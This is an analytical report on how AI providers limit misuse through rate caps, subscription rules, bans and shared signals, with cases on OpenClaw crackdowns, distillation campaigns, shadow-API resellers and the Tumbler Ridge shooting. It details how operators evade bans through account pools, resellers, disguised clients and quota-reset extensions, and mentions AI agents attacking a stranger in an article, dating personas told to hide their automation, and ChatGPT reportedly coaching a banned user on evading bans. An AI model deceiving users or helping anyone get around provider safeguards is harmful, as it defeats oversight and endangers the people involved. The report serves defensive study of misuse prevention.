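An agent that exceeds a per-minute cap receives an error, often with the number of seconds to wait. Claude Code retries such temporary errors up to ten times, with longer and longer pauses, so the agent slows down and then continues. For sustained work at the lower tiers, the monthly spending cap matters more. Once a customer reaches it, Anthropic refuses all requests until the first day of the next month, unless it agrees to a higher limit. If each request cost one cent, an account at the Start tier could make 50,000 requests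 a month, and at full speed it would use them up in twelve and a half minutes.

These caps apply to the whole organisation, so extra keys do not add capacity. A thief who uses one of a company's keys draws on the company's allowance, so the company's legitimate requests may start to fail. The company can limit its losses by setting a lower cap for the key's workspace, a subdivision of the organisation.

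Subscription limits cover longer periods. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*, plans have a weekly limit and, except on verified accounts with the Ultra plan, a limit for each five-hour session. Some plans have another weekly limit for the company's Fable models. Under the rules Anthropic published in July 2025, a session begins with the user's first message, so someone who starts at 9 a.m. and uses up the allowance by 10 a.m. must wait until 2 p.m. The weekly limit stops anyone from exhausting one session's allowance after another, day and night.

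### How many accounts a job needs

A user who wants more than one account's allowance can spread the work over several. If a job takes *J* requests, each account may make *Q* requests a day, and the work has to be finished in *T* days, the number of accounts needed is:

*A* = *J* / (*Q* × *T*), rounded up

The dating-app network from the September report sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. If each message took one request and each account were capped at 850 requests a day, the network would need 199 accounts to do the same, or 2,360,000 / (850 × 14). That cap is roughly what each account averaged at the peak of the largest campaign Anthropic has found to copy Claude's abilities, when more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Halving the cap would raise the number of accounts needed to 397. With ten accounts at the 850-request cap,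 sending the same messages would take about nine months.

Bans and limits reinforce each other here. If the provider closes each account after *L* days, and *L* is shorter than *T*, the operator uses up *J* / (*Q* × *L*) accounts in total. If each account lasted two days, the operator would need 1,389 accounts instead of 199. Whether that would make the operation unprofitable depends on the price of a replacement account.

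Anthropic's API limits are much looser than 850 requests a day. The network averaged about 117 messages a minute, and even the lowest standard tier allows at least 1,000. The spending cap would have been the tighter constraint. A $500 cap spread over 2.36 million messages leaves about 0.02 cents for each, which is too little for conversation with a large model. The Scale tier's cap leaves about 8.5 cents, which is probably more than enough. So an established customer could have run the whole operation from one account without reaching a limit, but a new customer could not. This is a strong reason to start new accounts with low limits, as Anthropic does by placing some of them in an Evaluation tier below the standard limits until they build up a history.

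### Harm that grows with volume

The dating network earned its money through volume, giving users a quota of messages and selling refills for in-app coins. According to Anthropic, Claude had instructions never to reveal that the personas were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. The studio mixed in roughly one real person for every three personas, mainly to make video calls and follow users on social media. It paid these workers per message and per call, and another company's model suggested replies for them.

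The personas messaged at least 25,000 people, so each person received at most about 94 messages on average. If a limit had halved the number of messages, the studio could have kept up half as many conversations, or the same number at half the pace. Either would have cost the studio money and spared some of the victims. A ban worked even better while it lasted, because the personas could not reply without a model.

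Other harm takes very few requests. One reseller's customer took about an hour to draft the orthopoxvirus grant application described earlier. An agent may need only one command to wipe a company's backups, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did so in a single article. Any quota high enough for an ordinary customer's daily work also allows these requests.

Searching for software flaws falls somewhere in between. A Chinese-speaking group ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The work took thousands of requests to a program that translates software into readable code, and each result went back to the model. A tighter rate limit would have slowed the search, perhaps in proportion, but a group that has found six flaws is hardly less dangerous than one that has found twelve.

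The number of requests can also be a poor guide to the size of an operation. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented servers and an ordinary scanning program to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. A model might write the software for such a search in a few hundred requests, and that software can then run for months without coming near a provider's limits.

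### What the limits are for

Anthropic says it designed its API limits to prevent abuse while disrupting ordinary customers as little as possible. It also cites the commercial aims of sharing capacity fairly and protecting customers from spending more than they meant to. For subscriptions, it has emphasized capacity. In a 2025 version of *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, the company reserved the right to add weekly and monthly caps "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users".

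In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits in an email to subscribers, which Stark Insider (2025) reproduced. The company cited rule-breaking such as account sharing and reselling access, along with people who ran Claude around the clock, but its concern was the strain on capacity. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of users. VentureBeat reported that most subscribers to the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could still run one agent day and night, and often two.

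In a reply in the forum thread *Google AI Ultra changed limits?*, Google presented its plans' new quotas and paid credits as "greater control and a seamless path to scale" and did not mention misuse.

A limit's purpose matters because one meant to ration capacity will rise when there is capacity to spare, whatever the risk. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised the weekly limits on most paid plans by 50% for three and a half months. Subscribers can also buy credits to continue past a limit at any time. These are reasonable ways to sell computing, but they would make no sense for a safety limit.

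Anthropic's documentation gives no figure for how much misuse its limits prevent. Some indirect evidence suggests that the limits hinder criminals. Anthropic reports that fraudulent resellers feed stolen keys and logins into their networks and replace them as they run out, which they would not have to do if one account could serve all their customers. This shows that the limits make more work for resellers, but not that their customers did less harm.

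The 2026 promotion raised the limits on the Pro, Max and Team plans but not the free plan. Anthropic could learn more by comparing confirmed misuse in the two groups before, during and after those months. If fraud that depends on volume rose only on the plans with raised limits, the old limits had been preventing some of it.

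## Restrictions on using subscriptions with outside agent tools

A provider can also decide which software a subscription covers. Under such a plan restriction, the customer keeps the account and access to the model but has to use approved tools or pay another way. In 2026, Anthropic and Google both enforced such restrictions against people who ran OpenClaw, but in very different ways.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. By early March it had 247,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Users could connect it to a model with an API key and pay per token, or log in with a flat-price subscription, which was far cheaper for heavy work.

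Such a login uses an OAuth token, which the provider intends for its own software, such as Claude Code or Google's coding tool Antigravity. A plug-in can pass the token to OpenClaw, which then sends its requests to the servers that software uses.

### Two crackdowns in February

Early in 2026, Anthropic introduced what VentureBeat called "client fingerprinting", a way to detect whether a request really comes from Claude Code. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) reported that by 18 February Anthropic had also updated its terms to prohibit using subscription logins in outside agents. Developers of other products were to use API keys and could not route their users' requests through Claude plans. Engineer's Codex recounts that after an outcry, Anthropic said nothing was changing. Some subscribers continued to run OpenClaw on their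 Claude logins.

Google suspended Antigravity users before it explained the suspensions. PiunikaWeb (2026) dates the first wave of complaints to around 12 to 14 February. Users, some of them on the $250-a-month AI Ultra plan, began receiving a 403 error, the web code for refused permission. Google told them in the notice that it had disabled the service because they had violated its terms, but did not name the tool responsible.

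Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote that "malicious usage" had badly slowed the service for other customers and that Google had needed a quick way to stop that usage, VentureBeat reported on 23 February. He acknowledged that some of these users had not known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access. PiunikaWeb reported him as saying that over 90% of the traffic in many of the blocked accounts came from outside software.

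Google said it had cut off access only to Antigravity. But in the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one subscriber posted a reply from Google's support staff saying that the suspension also covered Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding tool) and anything else that used the same private interface. A few people reported losing their entire Google accounts, including email. One of them showed PiunikaWeb's readers a notice that cited a policy violation but did not mention OpenClaw, so the cause of that loss is uncertain.

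On 27 February, Google reversed the suspensions. *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which welcomed back everyone whom Google had recently restricted for using third-party tools. In the thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, Google staff described a "system-wide automated unban". Google did not say in either place how many accounts were involved, and it kept the rule.

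Most of those who complained said openly that they had used OpenClaw or a similar tool, so they were not false positives. Google reversed its decision because it thought the punishment was too harsh or was losing it too much goodwill.

Some observers suspected a commercial motive, because Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI. The first Google suspensions came at about the same time or slightly earlier, so they are unlikely to have been retaliation. Retaliation is harder to rule out for Anthropic, which acted seven weeks later, but Anthropic kept selling OpenClaw's users access to its models.

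### Anthropic puts agents on a meter

Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced on 3 April that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools. The change took effect at noon Pacific time the next day, starting with OpenClaw. According to the email reproduced in *Tell HN*, subscribers could keep using OpenClaw with the same Claude login if they turned on "extra usage", which Anthropic billed separately by the amount used.

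Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit. *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* lists the amounts as $20 for Pro, $100 or $200 for the two Max plans and $200 for Team. Anthropic also offered discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin had tried to negotiate but said they got only a week's delay. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product before locking out open-source software.

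In May, Anthropic announced another arrangement, which Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described as a monthly credit for outside agent tools, separate from the plan's ordinary limits. According to Zed (2026), a code editor that can run Claude Code, the credit was to start on 15 June at $20, $100 or $200 a month. Customers who used it up would pay standard API prices or wait for the next month. The credit would also have applied to the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, and to `claude -p`, a command that lets a script run Claude Code.

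Anthropic called this change off on the day it was due to start. In a note dated 15 June in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, the company said that the SDK, the command and third-party apps all still drew on subscription limits. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic promised advance notice of any future change.

That note seems to conflict with what some users saw. In July, Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a warning from Pi, an outside coding agent, that using it with a Claude login would be charged per token. Most likely, Anthropic treats programs built on its own SDK differently from those that take the login token and contact the model themselves. The warning may also have been out of date. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* allows for either treatment. It says the company may let paid subscribers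 use "certain third-party tools" and may charge that use to credits instead of the plan, but it does not list the tools.

Since 7 October, Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credits. Subscribers can spend these on the Claude API with a key from a linked account, which presumably lets them run an outside framework at no extra cost until the credits run out.

Google has changed its position less. Its additional terms for Antigravity now list "using OpenClaw with Antigravity OAuth" as an example of a breach that can lead to suspension or termination. The table shows the two companies' current rules.

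| How the subscriber reaches the model | Anthropic | Google Antigravity |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app | The plan covers it | The plan covers it |
| A script or outside program that launches the provider's unmodified tool | `claude -p` draws on plan limits | The terms leave this unclear |
| An outside tool that uses the subscription login itself | Allowed at Anthropic's discretion, possibly at extra cost; tools that disguise themselves are forbidden | Forbidden |
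| An outside tool with an API key | Allowed at metered prices | Allowed; Google recommends this route |

In *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print)*, a developer asked Google about an extension that starts the official Antigravity tool and never touches the login token. This would avoid the main problem with OpenClaw's method, but Google's clause also forbids using the service "in connection with products not provided by us", so it is unclear whether the extension is allowed. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* is more specific. It lets a platform host an unmodified copy of Claude Code if each user signs in with their own account, but developers may not collect users' Claude logins or route their requests through plan credentials. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice.

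### What an agent costs when it runs all day

Suppose an agent makes one request a minute, day and night. Each request sends 50,000 tokens of instructions and earlier results, and the model writes 500 tokens in reply. In April, The Next Web gave the API price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The agent's daily bill is then:

- Input: 1,440 requests × 50,000 tokens = 72 million tokens, or $216.
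- Output: 1,440 requests × 500 tokens = 720,000 tokens, or $10.80.

That makes $226.80 a day and about $6,800 in a 30-day month, or 34 times the price of a $200 plan.

Most of the bill is for sending the same text repeatedly, so it depends heavily on how well the tool reuses text the provider has already processed. If 90% of the input is reused and costs a tenth of the normal price, the total falls to about $52 a day, or $1,555 a month. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reports that Anthropic designs its own tools to maximise this reuse. In this example, a tool that reuses nothing costs more than four times as much to serve as one that reuses 90% of its input, which gives Anthropic a reason to treat an outside tool differently from its own even when both do the same work.

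Published estimates vary widely. Zed, which has an interest in the matter, puts the subsidy for heavy agent use at 15 to 30 times the subscription price. The Next Web says a single OpenClaw agent can use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing in a day. It also estimates that each task costs 50 cents to $2, so reaching even $1,000 would take at least 500 tasks in a day, and that figure probably describes an extreme user.

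A flat price, like a gym membership, depends on most customers using much less than they could. It therefore matters which program uses a plan's allowance, although subscribers had a good point when they answered the cost argument by saying that their plans already had limits. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 each, or $20,000 in total. If 94 of them each use $100 worth of computing and six run the efficient all-day agent, assuming the plan's limits allow it, the computing costs about $18,700. A seventh all-day agent pushes the cost over $20,000, as do just two agents that reuse nothing.

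These are list prices, and the provider's own costs are presumably lower, so it would take more heavy use than this for the plan to lose money. Still, the example shows why a fairly small group could upset a plan's pricing. It also shows that the tool a subscriber uses is only a rough guide to what they cost the provider. Running Claude Code all night is expensive too, while having OpenClaw sort the post once a day costs very little.

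### Which risks the rule reduces

Providers have a reasonable safety argument for keeping subscribers inside their own tools. A provider can make its tool require confirmation before a dangerous command, fix a flaw for everyone with an update, and record what the user approved. Google's terms for Antigravity allow it to store users' interactions and let employees review them. With an outside framework, the provider sees the requests but cannot control what the software does with the replies.

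OpenClaw also had security problems. It lets a model run commands and open files on the user's machine, and VentureBeat wrote in February that it could often run into "security and guardrail issues". Other companies were already building safer ways for businesses to use it.

But neither company gave OpenClaw's flaws as its reason. Google cited overload and its terms of service, and VentureBeat noted at the time that Google had not presented the move as a security measure. Anthropic cited an "outsized strain on our systems" in its April email, which a user posted in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. Both companies let users keep running OpenClaw with a paid API key. Anthropic even let them keep the same account and login, so only the billing had to change, which does not make OpenClaw's security flaws any less dangerous.

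Some of the rules reduce risk. If users no longer give their subscription logins to outside software, a flaw in that software cannot leak them. An API key can also leak, but its owner can cancel just that key and cap spending on it. The ban on routing other people's requests through a plan hinders reseller networks. The ban on tools that pose as Claude Code protects detection, because a provider that compares an account's traffic with typical Claude Code traffic needs to know which traffic really comes from Claude Code.

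An agent on a user's machine can delete the wrong folder, follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or publish an attack on a stranger, regardless of how its owner pays. Anthropic applies the same Usage Policy to its apps and its API, so harmful uses were already forbidden on both.

A higher price may still prevent some harm from neglected agents. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh kept running for another six days. At the rates in the example above, six days would cost between $311 and $1,361, compared with about $40 of a $200 monthly plan. That bill would give a hobbyist a reason to check on the agent or switch it off, but it wouldn't deter a criminal with a stolen key, because somebody else is paying.

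### Whether the users had fair treatment

The suspended subscribers' first complaint was that they could not have known the rule. When Google began suspending people, the clause that users quoted in *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* forbade using the service with "products not provided by us" and did not mention OpenClaw. A careful reader might have worked out that the clause covered borrowed logins, but read literally it would also cover opening a project in another company's editor, so people could learn little from it about what would get them suspended. Several other providers allowed subscribers to connect outside tools this way, and OpenAI continued to allow it after Anthropic changed its terms.

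Google has since closed most of that gap by naming OpenClaw in the clause and adding Claude Code and OpenCode to its FAQ, but these clarifications did not reach every user. In March, a user wrote in a forum thread headed *WARNING* that Google's Gemini model had recommended a forbidden tool to him the day before Google banned him. Google's staff replied by quoting the clause.

The second complaint was that the penalty was too severe. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a subscriber pointed out that Google already had five-hour and weekly caps, and asked it to slow agents that reached them instead of closing accounts. Others, in *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, said that they went days without a reply, that support teams sent them back and forth, and that Google kept charging the subscription fee. One company reportedly lost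 half its Pro accounts in a day. Forum posts like these overrepresent angry customers, but Google's later promises of clearer steps and better warnings suggest that it accepted part of the criticism.

Google also had a duty to its other customers, who had paid for a service that had become slow, and Mohan said capacity was limited. Some people in the same thread took Google's side. One thought the terms clearly reserved subscriptions for official tools and required an API key for everything else. Another, who kept customer data on Google's systems, felt safer after the suspensions. The existing caps might not have solved the problem, since some users were working around them. In the thread *Appeal*, a suspended user admits to running an extension that sent automatic messages to trigger early resets of his quota.

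The overload justified stopping the traffic quickly, but it does not explain why Google had to disable the accounts. If Google could tell that over 90% of an account's traffic came from outside software, it could probably have refused those requests, named the tool in the error message and left Antigravity working. Users might then have disguised their tools better, but suspending them would have been easier to defend because the error message would have warned them about the rule.

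Anthropic's April change came closer to this. Anthropic gave less than a day's notice of enforcement, which is very little for someone whose business depends on an agent. The Next Web reported that some users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much. But subscribers kept their accounts and their access to Claude Code, and they could pay to continue using outside tools.

Google's new procedure for restoring accounts has had mixed results. After his first suspension, the man with the quota extension acknowledged the rule on a form and got his account back in three days. He assumed that OpenClaw had been the problem, so he stopped connecting it but left the extension running, and Google suspended him again. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, another user reports sending the form several times without an answer. A third, in *Appeal Request*, says that he had used only Google's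 own tools. If that is true, he had no violation to acknowledge on the form.

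## Whether banned users come back

A ban closes an account, but the person who used it can often get another. How much the ban hurts depends on what the replacement costs and how much work it does before the provider catches it too. For a large operation, replacement adds a charge to every request:

Extra cost per request = *P* / *U*

*P* is the price of a replacement account plus the value of the time spent getting it, and *U* is the number of requests the user sends from it before the provider closes it.

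### Why the number of bans misleads

A hypothetical fraud ring needs 85,000 requests a day. It runs 100 accounts at 850 requests a day each, the same cap as in the dating-app example. A replacement account costs $5. After expenses other than accounts, the ring earns one cent per request, or $25,500 over 30 days. The table shows what is left after the ring pays for its accounts.

| Average life of an account | Requests per account | Accounts used in 30 days | Spending on accounts | Profit |
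|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25,500 | 100 | $500 | $25,000 |
| 2 days | 1,700 | 1,500 | $7,500 | $18,000 |
| 12 hours | 425 | 6,000 | $30,000 | −$4,500 |

If the provider bans each account after two days instead of 30, it issues fifteen times as many bans, but the fraud ring keeps 72% of its profit. If accounts last only 12 hours, the ring loses money, so a sensible operator gives up after a few hundred bans. The provider would then report 1,500 bans in a month when the fraud continued and far fewer in the month when it stopped. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans in half a year is similarly hard to interpret, because one persistent network can account for thousands of them.

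The ring breaks even at 500 requests per account, or about 14 hours of use. A provider can also raise that point by making accounts more expensive, which is the economic argument for identity checks. If a replacement cost $50, the ring would lose money even if each account lasted five days.

The $5 figure is a guess, because the best price data are for social media accounts. For their 2013 study *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Kurt Thomas and colleagues bought Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months for about four cents each. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in 2025, tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. The average was $0.26 with an American phone number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. An account for heavy use of a model also needs a way to pay, so it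 probably costs more than a fake social media account.

Free trials further lower the cost of replacing a banned account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that hackers, including state-linked groups, pool accounts, replace them automatically and use trial offers to subsidise their work. If a new account's free credit is worth more than the account costs to set up, the operator gains a little from each replacement.

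The cost of extra accounts doesn't deter someone who needs only a few dozen answers, because that means paying for just one or two. The delay may matter more than the money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a way to account for such delays. A hypothetical developer hires testers to measure how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards, then uses a model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would discourage.

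In such a model, bans delay users. Suppose a novice needs 20 long sessions with a model to learn something dangerous, each account survives two sessions, and a new account takes three days to get. The novice needs nine replacements, which add 27 days. Some people would give up, and the provider would get ten chances to notice those who continued. But if the novice can buy instant access from a reseller, the delay disappears.

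### AI companies that kept returning

The best-documented cases of banned users returning involve distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accuses several Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude.

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 accounts, to three of them: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a distillation campaign against Claude. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter described 25,000 fake accounts, and *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*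 (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the dates and the number of exchanges. The table adds three campaigns from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek | about 24,000 | over 16 million | before 23 February | about 670 |
| Alibaba | about 25,000 | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | about 1,150 |
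| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | ten days | about 56 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | ten days in June | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 270 |

The averages differ by a factor of fifty, so the number of accounts in a campaign is a poor guide to how much the campaign obtained. The averages also don't show how long accounts lasted, since an account may sit idle or the work may be split among several accounts.

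Moonshot's figure is low because, according to Anthropic, the company was using Claude to answer its own customers, who thought they were talking to Moonshot's Kimi model. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is fewer than many ordinary users make, so neither a rate limit nor a search for unusually busy accounts would have caught these accounts.

Two of the companies that Anthropic named in February returned within months, on a larger scale. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, about seven times the February figure, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about eighty times the earlier total. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but if the attributions are right, neither company stopped after being caught.

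Alibaba returned faster. Its traffic ran through two main pools of accounts, one with nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba "quickly" moved its traffic to the other. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours or days the move took, but an operator with a second pool ready doesn't have to wait for replacement accounts.

Anthropic's September total for Alibaba is more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, in the record campaign mentioned earlier, which peaked at nearly 3 million a day. The June letter covered 28.8 million, or about 640,000 a day. Even if all of those fell in May or later, at least 122 million remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. So the traffic seems to have more than tripled after Anthropic knew about the campaign. The September total may include older traffic that Anthropic had not linked to Alibaba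 by June, which would make the real growth smaller. But the campaign did run into July, and Anthropic says the answers helped to train three successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The accusations are contested. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article about the letter in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published. In September, China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar allegations from US agencies as groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry spoke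 the day before Anthropic published its September report, so it was not responding to the details in that report.

Researchers outside the companies have also asked for more proof. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several saw no evidence for the American claims about Kimi K3. OpenAI has since accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). This gives Anthropic's account some support, although OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with Moonshot.

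In judging whether bans work, attribution matters more than whether distillation is wrong. Anthropic can count the exchanges in its own records, but to show that a banned customer returned, it has to connect the old and new accounts to the same people. Shared resellers make that difficult. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a surviving account could belong to a different customer of the same reseller.

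### Access through a reseller

A banned user who goes to a reseller does not need an account with the provider. When the provider closes one of the reseller's accounts, the reseller can send the customer's next request through another, and the customer may never notice. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which are services that sell access to well-known models in regions where the developers don't offer it, without disclosing how they obtain it. They found 17 such services in code connected to 187 research papers, most of which had passed peer review. They started with papers from two 2024 conferences, where 21 of the 92 projects that used a model's API relied on at least one shadow API. These figures show that many customers are ordinary researchers,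 often in China, but they don't measure the size of the whole market or how many customers had been banned.

The models these customers get may be much worse than the official versions. Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services in detail. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when accessed through Google and about 37% through the shadow services. Some sellers may be passing off a cheaper model as a famous one, though the tests cannot prove it. The other 14 services may be better or worse.

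The ban therefore still limits a malware author who appears to have come back but is paying for a leading model and getting a weak one. The services are also unreliable. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

Anthropic says that some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers, and that SenseTime bought such records. It says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect training data. A reseller with this second income can lose more accounts and still profit, because each request is worth more to it than the customer pays.

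### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them pupils, before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier, in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it to the police, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

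OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violent activity, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company discovered the account only after the police had named her, and then gave it to the police (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). O'Leary does not say when Van Rootselaar opened it.

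In September, the American magazine Mother Jones published an account of what it said were the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says the chatbot gave her tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI has lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, so they may settle what happened.

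British Columbia sued OpenAI in California the same month. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It argues that one phone call could have prevented the killings. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it was committed to working with governments and the police. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

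OpenAI had spent several months revising its rules for reporting users to police by the time O'Leary wrote her letter. Its staff can now report a user who has not named a target, a method and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary said the company would report the June 2025 account if it found the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users that prioritises the most dangerous, and regular reviews of the thresholds for automatically flagging accounts.

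The case shows that someone OpenAI had banned after a human review for possible violence could use ChatGPT again without the company noticing. A single case cannot show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that a more effective ban would have saved anyone, because a ban takes away the model's help, and it is not yet clear how much the second account helped her or whether she needed any help.

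The ban may even have made it harder for staff to notice the risk she posed. If she had kept using the original account, they could have read any new flag alongside the conversations that had worried them in June. Her second account lacked that history. This supports linking a returning user to the old file, but only weakly supports leaving the original account open, because ChatGPT would have continued to answer her.

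O'Leary does not explain how the name led to the second account. If both accounts were in Van Rootselaar's real name, staff could have found the second one earlier by searching for that name. The search would also return other people with the same name, so staff would have to check each match. That would be impractical for millions of banned accounts, but it seems reasonable for the few that staff have considered reporting to the police.

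A police report concerns the person, so opening another account does not undo it. A mistaken report can also do more harm than a mistaken ban. People write about violence in novels, in anger and in fear, and armed police may come to an innocent user's door. OpenAI's old standard protected these users by requiring signs of an imminent attack. But if the province's allegation is true, the people who had read the conversations thought even then that this case was serious enough to report.

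### Closing a whole network at once

If a provider closes an operator's accounts one by one, the operator can replace each account and learn what gave it away. Anthropic says it now tries to trace resellers' accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the organisation more broadly. In the dating-app case, Anthropic closed the studio employees' own accounts as well as the studio's throwaway accounts.

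Closing a network of accounts all at once interrupts the service and destroys accounts that the operator has paid for but not yet used. Thomas and colleagues tested this with Twitter by building a detector that found several million accounts from the merchants they had studied. Twitter disabled 95% of those accounts. When the researchers ordered more immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts they received were already suspended. Two weeks later, the figure had fallen to 54% because the merchants were restocking.

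So a large sweep disrupted the market badly, but only briefly. Losing access for two weeks could be decisive for a criminal in the middle of a break-in, but it only modestly delays a company that collects training data over several months. Alibaba seems to have avoided most of the delay by keeping a second pool.

A sweep also affects more bystanders. The 20,000-account network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, some of whom may have thought they were using a legitimate service. The provider can also link unrelated accounts by mistake. If 2% of the accounts in a sweep of 5,000 are wrongly linked, 100 customers lose access because of what strangers did.

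### Watching an account before closing it

To find the rest of a network, a provider may have to leave a known account open for a while. If it spots one account in the hundred-account fraud ring and bans it immediately, the ring loses 1% of its capacity until it spends another $5 to replace it. If the provider instead watches for a week and finds the other 99, the known account makes 5,950 more requests in the meantime, but closing all 100 together then prevents 85,000 requests for every day the ring needs to rebuild. Waiting prevents more requests than it allows if rebuilding takes more than about two hours.

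That calculation is valid only if each request does a little harm. It fails for the attackers who took over a company's cloud systems in three hours, because watching them for a week would give them time to do it again elsewhere. In such a case, the provider should first stop the harmful requests, then look for related accounts in the records it already has.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not say whether it left accounts open on purpose to observe this. A well-organised operator can change course within a day, so a provider that reviews suspicious networks once a week will usually lag behind such changes.

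Watching a suspicious account reduces privacy, because staff read more of what a possibly innocent customer writes. But it can also protect that customer from a mistaken ban, which would do more harm than the extra scrutiny. A week of ordinary work may clear up a suspicion based on one afternoon of unusual activity.

Providers can also make accounts less valuable to someone who is copying the model. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Each request is then worth less to the copier, so the operation becomes unprofitable sooner even if accounts last as long as before. Summarising does nothing against a user who wants the answer itself, such as a working piece of malware.

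### Sharing signals between companies

An operator can often use the same card, phone number or server with several providers. If these cost $5 to set up and work with five providers, the cost is $1 per provider. If one provider bans the operator without telling the others, the other four accounts stay open. If that provider shares what it found with the others, the operator may lose all five accounts and have to pay the full $5 again.

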